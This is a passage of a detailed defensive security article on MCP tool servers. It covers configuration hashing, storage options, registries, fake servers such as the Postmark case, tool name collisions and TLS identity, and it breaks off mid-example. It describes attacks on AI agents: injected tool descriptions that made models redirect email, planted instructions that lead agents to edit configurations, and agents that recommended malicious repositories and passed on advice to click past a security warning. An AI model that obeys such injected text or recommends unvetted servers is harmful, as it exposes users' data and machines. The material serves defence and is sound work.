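SHA-256 is a standard hash function whose output is 64 hexadecimal digits. When Ana approves her entry, the client stores the name `notes` together with *A*, the SHA-256 hash of the entry.

Now suppose an attacker replaces the letter "l" in the package name with the digit "1":

```json
{"args":["-y","@examp1e/notes-server"],"command":"npx","env":{"NOTES_BACKUP_KEY":"..."},"url":null}
```

At the next start the client computes the hash again and gets a different value, *B*. The stored approval is for *A*, so the client doesn't start the server. It shows Ana the old and new lines with the changed character marked and prompts her to approve or reject the change. A client that compared only names would have found `notes` on its list and run the attacker's package.

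If a colleague only indents the file differently or moves `env` above `command`, the canonical text stays the same and Ana sees no prompt. Under Cursor's stricter rule, even an added space triggers one. That rule is easier to implement correctly, but it also prompts people about changes that have no effect, so they get used to approving prompts without reading them.

The four fields in the example are too few for a real client. Claude Code also accepts a `headersHelper` field, which holds a command that it runs in a shell whenever it connects to a remote server. An attacker could add that field without changing the URL. Belt's proposed hash also covers the transport type, but adding `headersHelper` wouldn't change that hash either. A client should hash the complete entry, including fields that it doesn't recognise.

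The `env` field creates a smaller problem. If the hash includes the value of Ana's backup key, she gets a prompt whenever she replaces the key. If the hash leaves out all values, an attacker can change them without triggering a prompt, and some environment variables determine which code a program loads. The entry can instead contain a reference to a secret that Ana stores elsewhere, and the hash then covers the reference.

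### Changes that leave the hash intact

The hash covers the command in Ana's file but not the program it runs. If an attacker publishes a malicious release of the notes package, `npx` can fetch it even though the entry and its hash, *A*, haven't changed. Belt lists this among the attacks on name-only approval, but his own remedy wouldn't detect it. Specifying an exact version in the argument helps, and so does storing a hash of the package itself.

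A script in the repository raises the same problem, because an entry that runs `node server.js` doesn't change when someone edits `server.js`. Mindgard therefore wants the client to also hash the files an entry refers to. This works for one script but gets harder when that script loads others.

Attackers have already separated the launch command from the harmful code in this way. In June 2026, SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* analysed the Miasma worm, which had affected 121 repositories. The worm used seven kinds of configuration file for tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and npm, and each file contained only a short command to run `.github/setup.js`. That script was more than four megabytes long and loaded a program that stole passwords and keys. A content-based approval would have raised a prompt when the launch command first appeared, but not if the attacker had later swapped the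 script.

One commit that SafeDep examined also weakens Mindgard's proposal to show the user a change's author. The attacker left the commit unsigned, used the author name "github-actions", and described the commit as a dependency update. Git accepts any author name, so a prompt should show the changed lines first and treat the name as a hint.

Which program the command runs also depends on the machine, because Ana's entry gives `npx` without a full path. Datadog Security Labs tested a repository whose Claude Code settings made the system search the project's own `bin` folder first when looking for programs. Claude Code 2.1.185 then ran the project's `git` instead of the ordinary one, before the user's first prompt. An attacker could presumably supply a false `npx` the same way. A full path in `command` removes most of this risk, although the program at that path may look up others by name.

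A URL can also change while the text of its configuration entry stays the same, because Claude Code lets an entry take part of the URL from an environment variable. The client therefore needs to hash the URL after filling in the variable.

It also needs to check the entry it will use. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the same name appears in several places, Claude Code uses a user's private entry for a project instead of the entry in the shared project file. A process running as the same user could add a private entry called `tickets` to `~/.claude.json` without changing the team's file. The shared entry would still match its hash and pass code review, but Claude Code would connect to the address in the private entry. Claude Code shows a warning about such a conflict in its list of servers, but Ana may not open that list for weeks.

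### Where to keep the configuration

A hash helps the client notice when the configuration has been edited. Who can edit it depends on where Ana or her company stores it. The hardest case to protect against is a process running under Ana's own user account.

| Place or method | What it prevents | What a same-user process can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's file with strict permissions | Edits by other users of the machine | Edit the file, including after Ana has marked it read-only |
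| Administrator-managed settings | Edits to the managed entries | Add entries that the policy allows, or start an altered client |
| Operating system's credential store | Theft of secrets by reading the configuration | Redirect the client, which then sends the secret itself |
| Separate account | Access to files that belong to the other account | Make requests through the connection that Ana uses |
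| Gateway with the server list | Edits to the list and theft of the tokens it holds | Point Ana's client at a false gateway, or use her access to the real one |

**File permissions** can stop other users of a shared computer from reading Ana's configuration. Marking the file read-only gains her little, because any program that runs as Ana can remove the mark. Making the administrator's account the file's owner doesn't help much either while Ana owns the folder, because such a program can move the file away and create another. Claude Code also has to be able to write to `~/.claude.json`, for instance when she switches a server off.

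Permissions can't stop a coding agent that follows a planted instruction, because the agent also runs as Ana, but a restriction inside the client can. A setting from 30 October, `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, stops Claude Code's file-editing tools from writing outside the folders the user is working in, whatever permission mode she has chosen (Anthropic, 2026). If Ana works in a project folder, an agent following a planted instruction can't use those tools to edit the configuration in her home directory. The setting doesn't cover shell commands. To stop one from making the same edit, she also needs a sandbox, an operating system restriction on what the agent's commands can reach.

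**Administrator-managed settings** are the strongest of these options for a company that wants to keep its agents on developers' own computers. In Claude Code, an administrator can supply server entries that take precedence over all others. If the company supplies `tickets` this way, a private entry with the same name can no longer override it. The attacker can still add `tickets-search` with his own address, and the model might use it, so the company also needs an allowlist of the only servers the client may use. A denylist is less effective because the attacker can register a new address.

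Any local copy the client keeps of settings received over the network also needs protection. Anthropic says that since 31 October, Claude Code has refused to use a stored copy that fails verification. How well this protects the settings depends on the key. If Anthropic signs them with a key that never reaches the laptop, a process running as Ana can't forge a copy that passes. That process can still alter her shell startup file so that typing `claude` starts a modified client with no policy.

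**A credential store**, such as Keychain on macOS, encrypts secrets and can restrict which applications read them. It hides the token, but the URL stays in the configuration file. If an attacker changes the URL, the genuine client may fetch the token from the store and send it to the attacker's server. Application restrictions also vary, and some systems release a secret to any program run by the same user once that user has logged in.

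Sources differ on what Claude Code keeps there. Mitiga found OAuth tokens in plain text in `~/.claude.json`. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stores the client secret, a password that identifies the application to a provider, in the macOS Keychain or a separate credentials file. Of the tokens, it says only that they are stored securely. The two accounts concern different secrets and may concern different versions, so anyone who depends on the answer should check the file on their own machine. In June, Anthropic (2026) introduced a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading credential files, which helps against an agent but not against a program outside the sandbox.

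**A separate account** puts an operating system boundary between Ana's programs and the configuration. Her company could run the agent and its local servers as a user called `agent` and keep their settings in that user's files, which Ana's own programs can't open. A malicious package that she installs for some other purpose then can't edit the agent's entries. But coding agents often install packages themselves, and if this one runs a malicious package's install script, the script runs as `agent` and can change those same files. To prevent that, a third account or the administrator's has to own the configuration. The agent also needs access to Ana's source code, and setting that up is enough work that few individuals are likely to do it.

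**A gateway** moves the list of servers off the laptop. Ana's client has one entry, for the company's gateway, which keeps the ticket service's token and forwards her calls to that service. A process running under Ana's account no longer has a tickets entry to edit to redirect her ticket calls, but it can edit the gateway's entry and receive all her calls. If it copies her gateway credential, it can make calls as Ana, but it can't get the ticket service's token. The company has one address to protect and one place to inspect, and the benefit is largest when an administrator also controls the gateway entry.

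### Is a same-user attack worth defending against?

Anthropic declared Mitiga's report out of scope, reasoning that a program already running on the user's machine can do many things anyway. Mitiga calls that position "defensible on those terms" but argues that the relay differs from ordinary theft because it keeps working after a token is replaced, the user sees nothing, and the provider's logs look normal.

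Tampering with an agent's configuration does give a same-user process persistence, but the process can get it in other ways. It can add a line to Ana's shell startup file, replace the program that starts her client, or install something that runs whenever she logs in. Each would also let it steal the next token. If a client vendor had to treat every consequence of same-user access as a flaw in the client, no client could meet that standard.

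Mitiga's claim about invisibility is better supported. Security software on company computers commonly monitors the usual locations for setting programs to start automatically, but Mitiga says most teams don't monitor `~/.claude.json`. An attacker who can get lasting access by editing that file is therefore harder to detect than one using older methods. Defenders can remove this advantage by monitoring the file or making edits to it ineffective. This would make attacks harder but wouldn't stop every attacker, and nobody has measured how much harder.

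Anthropic's argument also doesn't apply to attackers who can't already run code on the user's computer. Breen's stranger has no program on the maintainer's computer until Claude Code starts one for him, and the author of an injected message can only make the agent do what its tools permit. Both use the configuration to get code running in the first place. Anthropic's answer to Breen relied instead on trust in the repository, which is a weaker argument because the maintainer gave that trust before the stranger's branch existed.

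The April 2026 dispute over OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* involves several of these situations. OX Security found that the official MCP kits run any command an application passes to them. If the command doesn't start a tool server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security called this a critical flaw at the core of MCP and asked Anthropic to restrict the commands, or at least to require developers to turn on a setting with a warning in its name.

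ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic and LangChain, whose software builds on the kits, described the behaviour as expected. Anthropic said that an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". The company later revised its security policy to recommend caution with stdio servers, and left responsibility for safe use with the developers of each application.

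Under its security policy, the Model Context Protocol project doesn't count it as a vulnerability when a malicious local server harms the client's machine, because the server runs with about the same privileges as the client that starts it. ARMO, another security company, adds that many older developer tools also have configuration files that run commands, such as VS Code's task files and npm's install scripts. A stdio entry exists to start the configured program, so a kit that refused to start it would be useless.

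OX Security's best evidence concerns applications that let other people write the configuration entry. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, accepted server settings from visitors who hadn't logged in, and OX Security found more than 915 copies of it open to the internet. Letta AI's website offered users only remote servers, but the researchers altered a request to specify a stdio server, and their command ran on the company's production machines. OX Security ran commands on six live platforms in all. Anthropic's statement about permission for a file change doesn't apply to these cases, because the attacker sends a web request and nobody sees a permission dialog. The applications' developers could have prevented these serious vulnerabilities by accepting only servers they had set up themselves.

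The statement fits the code editors better. OX Security counts Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Windsurf as vulnerable, but reports that only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. In Windsurf, the agent changed `mcp.json` without first showing the change, and the new server started immediately.

OX Security's headline figures of 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances are a poor guide to how many systems an attacker can reach, because a program that uses the kit to start one fixed server isn't exposed in this way. One of the proposed remedies, a list of permitted commands, had already failed at Flowise, another tool for building AI applications. Flowise allowed only certain programs, including `npx`, and the researchers used an `npx` option that runs any other command. To be useful, a list has to contain complete commands with their arguments,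 which a hash of the entry also records.

Still, a safer default in the kits would have taken Anthropic little effort. A warning in a setting's name might have made the developers of LangFlow or Letta AI think about where their commands came from, though it wouldn't stop an attacker.

### Keeping the approvals out of the attacker's reach

An approval by hash is only as trustworthy as the place that stores the hash. Breen acknowledges that, under his own proposal, a local attacker can change the stored hash along with the configuration. If Ana's client keeps *A* in an ordinary file, a process running under her account can edit the notes entry, compute *B* with the same few lines of Python, and replace *A* with *B*. At the next start, the edited configuration matches the stored hash, so the client doesn't detect the change.

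A trust store, where a client keeps its approvals, keys and pins, protects Ana only from attackers who can't modify the store or the client that reads it. An attacker who can replace the client can remove the check against the stored values.

An approval protects least when it is stored alongside the thing it approves. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes a repository that contains both a malicious server entry and a settings file that approves it. The user presses Enter once to trust the folder, and the server starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code ignores such approvals until the user has trusted the folder, so that keypress is the only obstacle. A client could avoid the problem by never accepting approvals from a file that comes with the project.

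An approval store in Ana's home directory is enough against someone who can only change the repository, provided the approval includes the entry's content. That covers MCPoison and Breen's pull request. Against an injected instruction, the store must also be outside the folders the agent can write to, and the agent's shell commands need the same limit as its editing tools. Belt's `.claude/settings.local.json` doesn't meet this requirement because it is in the project folder, where the agent does most of its work.

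A same-user process can write to both of those places, so the store needs protection that Ana's account can't override. On systems where the credential store releases a secret key only to the genuine client, the client could use that key to compute a message authentication code over its approvals. This code works like a signature, except that the same secret is used to create and check it. A process without the key can damage the approvals but can't forge one. It can still restore an old copy of the approvals with its valid code, such as one that includes a server Ana has since rejected, unless the client also keeps a counter in the credential store.

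The other option is to take the decision away from Ana's account. An administrator approves the entry, and the client accepts it from a file that only the administrator can write or from a signed copy that the company's server supplies. Ana can no longer add a server on her own, which will be inconvenient, but that restriction is reasonable for an agent with access to customer records. For her private notes, a hash in her home directory and a careful look at each prompt may be enough, as long as she knows that a malicious package could get past both.

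## Choosing the genuine server among lookalikes

A stored hash shows Ana whether a server entry has changed since she approved it, but the first installation has no earlier entry to compare against. If she picks a false server then, her client records the false entry and protects it from later changes. She therefore has to find out who publishes a server before she starts it, using a source that the attacker doesn't control.

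### Four checks before the first start

Suppose Ana is about to install her two servers for the first time.

1. She starts from the service provider's own site. She opens the ticket company's site at the address she already uses for work, finds its documentation on tool servers, and copies the URL or package name from there. A search result or a tutorial can tell her that a server exists, but she shouldn't take the address from it.
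2. She confirms who controls the name in the registry, if the server has an entry in one. The name should contain the company's own domain, or a GitHub account to which the company's site links. Copying and pasting is safer than comparing by eye, because a lookalike may differ by one character.
3. She compares the package's publisher and source repository. The npm page for her notes package names the account that published it and links to a repository. The publisher fills in that link himself, so a false package can link to the genuine code. Ana therefore also checks the other direction: the installation instructions in the genuine repository should name exactly this package.
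4. She records the exact version. Her entry for "notes" named none, so she changes the argument to `@example/notes-server@2.3.1` and writes down the publisher's account and the date. npm doesn't let a publisher put new code under an old version number, so a malicious release can't reach her until she edits the entry. The other packages that this one loads can still change, and fixing a package by its digest is a stricter method.

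The "tickets" server is remote, so Ana has no package to check. She needs only the host name from the provider's site and the registry name, if there is one.

Some providers publish no tool server, so any server that carries their name was made by someone else. A user then has to decide whether to trust that person with their data. The user can read the code or try the server on a machine that holds no credentials, but these checks are weaker evidence than a link from the provider.

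### What a registry name proves

The MCP project has an official Registry of publicly accessible servers, backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the catalogue PulseMCP, according to Model Context Protocol. The Registry holds only descriptions of the servers, while their code stays on npm or a similar service, according to Model Context Protocol's publishing tutorial.

A publisher has to prove control of the namespace, the first part of a server's name. At the end of November 2026, when Model Context Protocol's Registry was still a preview, the protocol's rules allowed two kinds of proof. A publisher who signs in through GitHub gets names that begin with `io.github.` followed by their account name. A publisher with a domain creates a key pair, puts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signs a timestamp with the private key. The Registry then fetches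 the public key to check the signature.

| Name in the Registry | What the publisher proved | What Ana still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| `example.tickets/support` | Control of the domain `tickets.example` | That her ticket company uses this domain |
| `io.github.tickets-example/support` | Control of the GitHub account `tickets-example` | That the company's site links to this account |
| `example.tickets-help/support` | Control of the domain `tickets-help.example` | The same as for the first name, but here the domain belongs to an attacker |

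All three names pass the Registry's check because it verifies that the publisher controls a domain or account, but not who owns it.

Only an Owner of a GitHub organisation can now publish servers under its name, whereas ordinary membership used to be enough. Someone who steals the organisation's registry token can still get around this rule. According to Model Context Protocol's warning to publishers, the token can be used to publish and overwrite any server under that name. The thief would presumably overwrite a server by adding a new version, since Model Context Protocol describes the metadata of a published version as immutable.

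The Registry also checks that the package belongs to the entry. An npm package must include its registry name in the `mcpName` field, and a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, must include the name in an annotation prescribed by the Model Context Protocol. This stops publishers from claiming someone else's package, but they can still copy the code into their own package and give it their own registry name.

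According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), versions of the Registry's software before 1.7.9 skipped the check on a container image whenever the service hosting the image replied that it had received too many requests. A publisher could then attach an image he didn't control to his own name. The record rates the severity as low, which seems right, because he could point to the image but not change it.

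Published descriptions of the rule for remote servers conflict. A guide by the software company StackOne says that a remote server's URL must be on the verified domain, but Model Context Protocol's tutorial says that the Registry doesn't verify control of the URL, whichever proof the publisher used. The tutorial is the better authority because it comes from the project itself, and assuming it is correct is safe even if StackOne is right. Ana should therefore check the host name in the URL against the company's documentation, even if the registry name is correct.

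A correct name also doesn't show that the code is harmless. Model Context Protocol's moderation policy describes the Registry as "quite permissive" and limits removal to illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. Servers with security vulnerabilities can stay, and so can servers with the same function, so Ana may find several for one service. When moderators remove a server, they mark it as deleted, but its description remains available. Model Context Protocol leaves other catalogues to drop their copies, so a malicious server can remain listed elsewhere after the Registry has removed it.

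### The false Postmark server

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025 the security company Koi disclosed that an npm package called `postmark-mcp` was secretly copying its users' outgoing mail to its publisher. He had taken the code of Postmark's own tool server from GitHub and released it on npm under the same name. Koi found 15 harmless versions before version 1.0.16, which added one line that blind-copied every message to an address belonging to the publisher.

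Users had little chance of noticing, because the email reached its recipient and the model received the usual report of success. Asking users to approve each call wouldn't have helped, because the server added the extra address after they had agreed.

Checking the publisher might also have reassured a careful user, since Koi describes him as a software engineer who used his real name and had legitimate projects on GitHub. Postmark's own site was the better source. After the disclosure, Postmark said it had published no tool server on npm and told customers to avoid any package in its name that its documentation doesn't list. The Registry's namespace check wouldn't have ruled the package out, because the publisher could have listed it under his own GitHub account.

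The Postmark-MCP package may have been only days old when it turned malicious, although Koi writes that such a tool can be legitimate for months first. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The download counts fit the shorter period, since Koi reports 1,500 a week and Cybersecurity Help reports 1,643 in total. If these dates are right, a rule against installing packages less than a month old would have blocked it.

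The harm is uncertain too. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the false server. For this estimate, it assumed that a fifth of a week's downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation. Automated systems also download npm packages, so the true number may be much lower.

Specifying an exact version number would have protected anyone who had installed an earlier release. An entry like Ana's original one would have fetched 1.0.16 at a later start. The publisher deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but the copies on users' machines kept working.

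### Malware that ran before any tool call

Apiiro, a software security company, reported two fake servers on 26 November 2026. Their publishers offered them on GitHub as helpers for Lighter and Aster, two cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. Users were supposed to download the code, add it to the configuration of Claude, Cursor or another agent, and ask about their points. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that in Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server started a hidden task as soon as the agent launched it and fetched the malware about 18 seconds later. On a later start, it fetched the malware after about 7 seconds.

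One program in the malware steals passwords and wallet data. Another watches the clipboard and, when the user copies a cryptocurrency address, replaces it with one of the attackers' 23 addresses.

Approving individual tool calls couldn't prevent this. The client has to start a local server, with the user's permissions, before it can ask which tools the server offers. The approval prompt appears only when the model requests a tool, and these servers acted before any request. A prompt to approve the server entry would have come in time, but the user would probably have accepted it, because it would have shown a command to start a program he had just downloaded for this purpose.

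The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900 since February, but that figure doesn't show how much the two servers earned, because the operation also used other repositories. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) counts 36 in total, including trading bots and wallet tools. GitHub had removed 17 of them by the day of Apiiro's report. None of the malware went through npm or PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, so the scanners that watch those registries never examined it.

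ThreatRoundup advises readers to add servers only from the vendor's own GitHub organisation or from a registry with verified publishers. Anyone who followed the first option and found that Lighter and Aster didn't link to these repositories would not have added the servers. The advice about registries is weaker, because anyone with a GitHub account can become a verified publisher.

### Stars, search results and an agent's advice

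People often judge a repository by its stars, which are public bookmarks on GitHub, and by how recently someone worked on it. Attackers can fake both. Of the 1,319 accounts that starred, copied or commented on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked as if someone had created them in batches. A bot made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes. One of the attackers' repositories came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run.

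Other attackers have used the same methods. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a fake copy of a tool server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker. The attackers created fake contributors and fake forks (public copies of a repository) to make the project look established. They also got the copy listed in MCP registries, according to Straiker, the company that discovered it.

The security company Island reported the largest count, about 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of these posed as tool servers or as skills (packaged instructions for an agent), and they had over 600 listings in public catalogues. Island also measured 14 million downloads, but that figure covers the whole operation, so it is a poor guide to how often the fake tool servers were downloaded.

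Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) reports that when Island's researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart server, both recommended the same malicious repository as their top choice. Claude Code, asked for a skill, recommended a legitimate one but also passed on the malicious one's installation steps, including advice to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, it looked at that repository more closely and refused. The article doesn't give the number of runs, so these examples don't show how often agents fail.

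One publisher's account name differed from a known developer's by a single character, and its profile closely copied the developer's. Both Ana and an agent that reads the page as documentation can easily miss this. If she wants her agent to search for servers, it is safer to have it search a catalogue that someone at her company has already reviewed, as Island also recommends. The reviewer can then do the four checks once for everybody.

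### Installation guides and abandoned links

Many users copy their first server entry from a guide. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers to find out how malicious servers could reach users. They sorted the routes into four groups:

| Route | Share |
|---|---|
| Package names that closely resemble a genuine one | 34% |
| Compromise of a popular server or of code it depends on | 28% |
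| Tutorials and documentation that lead to a malicious repository | 23% |
| Editor extension marketplaces with little vetting | 15% |

These are shares of guides, not attacks, so they don't show that a third of false servers reach users through misleading package names. They also add up to 100%, which suggests that each guide was counted under only one danger, although a single guide can expose readers to several.

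In the survey, 73% of the guides tell the reader to run `npx` directly on a GitHub address without checking what it fetches. Unless the address names a particular version, the command has the same weakness as Ana's original notes entry.

Maloyan and Namiot blame misleading names on a lack of namespace protection in npm and Python's registry, but npm does protect some names. A package name that begins with `@example/` belongs to a scope, and only people authorised by the scope's owner can publish there. Anyone can claim the same name without the scope. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a malicious package called `mcp-server-postgres`, whose publisher took the unscoped name to imitate the official, scoped server for the Postgres database. The package's install script sent out the name of the user's computer. Ana should therefore include the scope when she copies a package name.

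A registry link that was correct when listed can later lead to an attacker's code. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 server listings from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries, with 52,539 listings, only link to code stored elsewhere, nearly always on GitHub. Li and Gao requested every link and found 1,379 dead ones, 212 of which pointed to GitHub accounts that no longer existed. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days. An attacker can then register that name and create a repository with the old name, so the registry's listing leads to the attacker's code.

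Attackers can also exploit renamed accounts. When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects old links to the new account. The redirect ends if someone else registers the old name and recreates the repository there. Li and Gao found 304 listings that an attacker could take over in this way, 155 of them on MCP Store.

Together these are 516 listings, about 1% of those in the four registries. An attacker could probably have used somewhat fewer, because an account deleted less than 90 days earlier also looks free in this test, and GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular repositories' names. Li and Gao didn't take over any of the accounts. They reported the problem to the registries, so the current number may differ.

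They also found genuine accounts that were open to takeover. Some developers had pasted their own GitHub tokens into the sample configurations they submitted to mcp.so, a large public catalogue. The 5,659 configurations contained nine such tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Someone with a working token could change the code in the genuine repository without changing any of the names and links that Ana compares. Her recorded version would protect her only if she had installed the server before the change.

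### When two servers offer the same tool

Choosing the right ticket server doesn't guarantee that Ana's calls go to it. If she later adds another server, "helpdesk-search", that also offers a tool called `get_ticket`, her host has two tools with the same name, which is called a tool name collision. The host then has to track which server each tool belongs to. Hosts commonly do this by putting the server's name before the tool's name in the list they show the model.

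Li and Gao tested whether the host calls the tool that the model selects. They set up their own servers in Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline, and used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Claude Desktop could run only the Claude model. They ran each experiment five times for every combination of host and model, and compared the model's logged answer with the call that followed.

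Cursor showed the model the server's name with each tool but ignored that name when making the call, so it could call the wrong server. It always used the first tool with a matching name in its list, which followed the order of the entries in the configuration file. If "helpdesk-search" stood above "tickets", every call to `get_ticket` went to "helpdesk-search", even when the model had explicitly chosen "tickets". Li and Gao report this fault only for Cursor, and they told the makers of the affected hosts, so newer versions may behave differently.

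In Ana's case, the second server would then act as an imitation server. It wouldn't normally receive her token for the ticket company, because that token belongs to the other entry, so it couldn't fetch the real ticket.

Even when the host directs calls correctly, the model still has to choose between two tools with the same name. It does so largely by their descriptions, which the attacker can write to attract calls. The attack may also work without the model choosing the attacker's tool. In another of Li and Gao's tests, the description of an addition tool contained an instruction about a different server's email tool, and the model replaced the email's recipient with the attacker's address. This worked in most combinations of model and host in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, while Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call.

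A publisher's signature on the tool definitions can show who wrote a description, but not that it is honest. Before Ana adds a server, she can compare its tool names with those she already has, and switch off servers she no longer uses. The host could compare the names for her and refuse to load a second `get_ticket` until she chooses between the two.

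## Proving the identity of a running server

Even after Ana has chosen the right ticket server, her client has to verify at every connection that this server is the one answering. It can do this if it expects a named party, the answering machine proves that it holds that party's private key, and the client got the name or the matching public key from a place the attacker can't change.

The information an MCP server reports about itself meets none of these conditions. Nobody verifies the server's name and version, and a relay can copy the request number that each response repeats. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) concludes that MCP itself provides neither authenticity nor confidentiality for requests and responses, so many developers add signatures, message authentication codes or a secure transport. TLS protects Ana's "tickets" connection.

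### What the certificate for "tickets" proves

The rules for checking a server's name in TLS come from Saint-Andre and Salz (2023), in *Service Identity in TLS*, an internet standards document. They call the name the client expects its reference identity, and the name in the server's certificate the presented identity. When Ana asks for ticket 4182, her client compares the two during the TLS handshake, the exchange that opens the connection:

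1. The client takes `mcp.tickets.example` from the URL, looks up its network address and connects. Its opening message contains a fresh random value and the client's half of a key exchange, a procedure by which two parties agree on a secret even if others can read their messages.
2. The server sends its half of the key exchange and its certificate, which contains the name `mcp.tickets.example` and a public key.
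3. The server uses its private key to sign a hash of the handshake so far. The client's random value is part of that handshake, so an attacker can't reuse a signature from an earlier connection.
4. The client verifies the signature with the public key from the certificate. It also checks that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that the name matches the one from the URL.
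5. Both sides derive encryption keys from the shared secret. Only now does the client send Ana's token and the request for the ticket.

Anyone can connect to the ticket server and copy its certificate. The copy is useless without the private key, because the copier can't produce the signature in the third step.

A successful handshake therefore proves that the other end can use the private key of a certificate valid for `mcp.tickets.example`. It doesn't prove that the ticket company owns that name. A certificate may also contain an organisation's name, but Saint-Andre and Salz forbid clients from identifying a service by it, so Ana's client doesn't check it.

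The certificate doesn't cover the rest of the URL either. Suppose a hosting company runs tool servers for many customers under one host name and one certificate, with Ana's at `https://host.example/tickets`. An attacker who rents space there can point Ana's entry to his own server by changing only the path, and her client will see the same valid certificate as before.

A wildcard certificate, such as one for `*.tickets.example`, creates a similar uncertainty within the ticket company. It matches `mcp.tickets.example` and every other name with one label in front of the domain. If the company installs it on all its web servers, an attacker who takes over even the least important one can use its private key to impersonate the tool server.

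### The same check after someone edits the URL

If an attacker changes the URL in Ana's entry to `https://tickets-help.example/`, a domain he owns, every check still succeeds. A client normally takes its reference identity from its configuration or from a URL, so that identity is now `tickets-help.example`.

Stricter certificate checks wouldn't help, because either the certificate is valid or, as with the `http` localhost address in Mitiga's relay, there isn't one.

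The client therefore needs to get the expected name from somewhere other than the entry. A short list would be enough. It could state that the server called `tickets` must have the host name `mcp.tickets.example`. The client rejects an entry with any other host name, requires `https`, and relies on TLS to prove the server's identity. This needs no new cryptography and no help from the ticket company. For a server on a shared host, the list must also include the path.

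A hash of the approved entry also detects the change, but only on a machine where Ana has already approved the correct entry. A list that her company maintains works even on a new laptop or on the day she installs the server.

### Where the expected identity can come from

Shen and colleagues recommend a registry that stores a certificate or public key for each server. Clients check the server against this registry before connecting. Unlike a list of names, a list of keys also protects against an attacker who gets a certificate for the genuine name, but it must be updated whenever a key changes.

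*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an extension of MCP built around a registry of this kind, which lists users, agents and tools as well as servers. Both ends of a connection authenticate each other, and every operation carries a record of who requested it, on whose behalf, and how risky it is. The paper supports the design only with worked examples and a mapping of threats to controls, so its overhead and reliability in practice are unknown. Someone would also have to run the registry, and an attacker who can change which registry a client consults could supply false identities. A company with a dozen tool servers can get most of the benefit from a file that an administrator maintains.

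In mutual TLS, the client also has a certificate and signs the handshake with its own private key. This prevents a relay from connecting to the genuine server as Ana. The relay can accept Ana's connection and open a second one to the genuine server, but that server requires Ana's certificate and a signature over the second handshake. The relay has only her signature over the first, so the server refuses the connection. Mutual TLS doesn't help Ana's client detect a changed URL, because the client checks the server exactly as before.

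The attacker can then only run an imitation server, unless he also has a process running under Ana's user account on her machine that can read or use her private key.

Companies often combine mutual TLS with a private certificate authority. If Ana's client accepts only certificates from that authority for `tickets`, it rejects the attacker's certificate, which comes from a public authority. The client must still check the name on the certificate, or any other server with a certificate from the private authority could impersonate the ticket server. The rule also has to be stored outside the `tickets` entry, or the attacker can delete it when he changes the URL.

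SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of standards for naming running programs, or workloads. Each workload gets a name such as `spiffe://company.example/tickets-gateway` and a certificate that contains it, often valid for only hours. In a typical installation, a service on each machine queries the operating system or container platform for details about a process, such as its user account, before giving it a certificate. The name doesn't depend on a network address, so the company can move the program without changing the name that clients check for.

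This suits a company's own gateway and internal tool servers better than an outside ticket service, which would have to agree to exchange certificate authority keys with the company. It is also weaker on a laptop. If the rule for issuing a certificate depends only on the user account, a malicious program running as Ana qualifies for the same certificate as the genuine program.

A server can also publish a signed statement about itself. An individual draft on the IETF's document site proposes one format, though it isn't a standard. The MCP project has a working group on Server Cards, which it says will be standard documents describing servers, with a standard way to find them. A signature on such a document gives little protection if the client fetches the signing key from the same domain, because an attacker who has moved Ana's entry to his own domain can publish his own document and key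 there.

A draft by Capiscio, a vendor in this field, separates servers that present no identity from servers that merely claim one. A server needs a signed badge to go beyond a claim. The client checks that the badge's signature is valid, that the badge hasn't expired, that it comes from an issuer the client trusts, and that it belongs to the identity the server gave. The last check shows only that the badge matches the claim, so Ana's client also has to know which identity the ticket company uses.

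| Source of the expected identity | Does the client detect a URL changed to the attacker's domain? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's list of names or keys | Yes | Someone has to maintain and protect the list |
| Mutual TLS with public certificates | No, but the genuine server refuses a relay that lacks Ana's key | The service has to support client certificates |
| Mutual TLS with a private authority | Yes, if the client also compares the name | The company has to run an authority |
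| SPIFFE | Yes, if the client expects one particular name | Outside services rarely take part |
| Signed statement from the server | Only if the statement names the genuine host or key | An attacker can copy the statement |

### How mcp-attested works

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes the most fully specified signed statement for MCP servers. Alfredo Metere's company, Enclawed, makes a security-hardened gateway for AI agents. He wanted its agent to use Google's tool servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving the model every tool they offer. The resulting component, mcp-attested, also lets a server publish a signed document that the client checks before the first tool call.

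If Ana's ticket company took part, it would publish something like this at `https://mcp.tickets.example/.well-known/enclawed-clearance.json`:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
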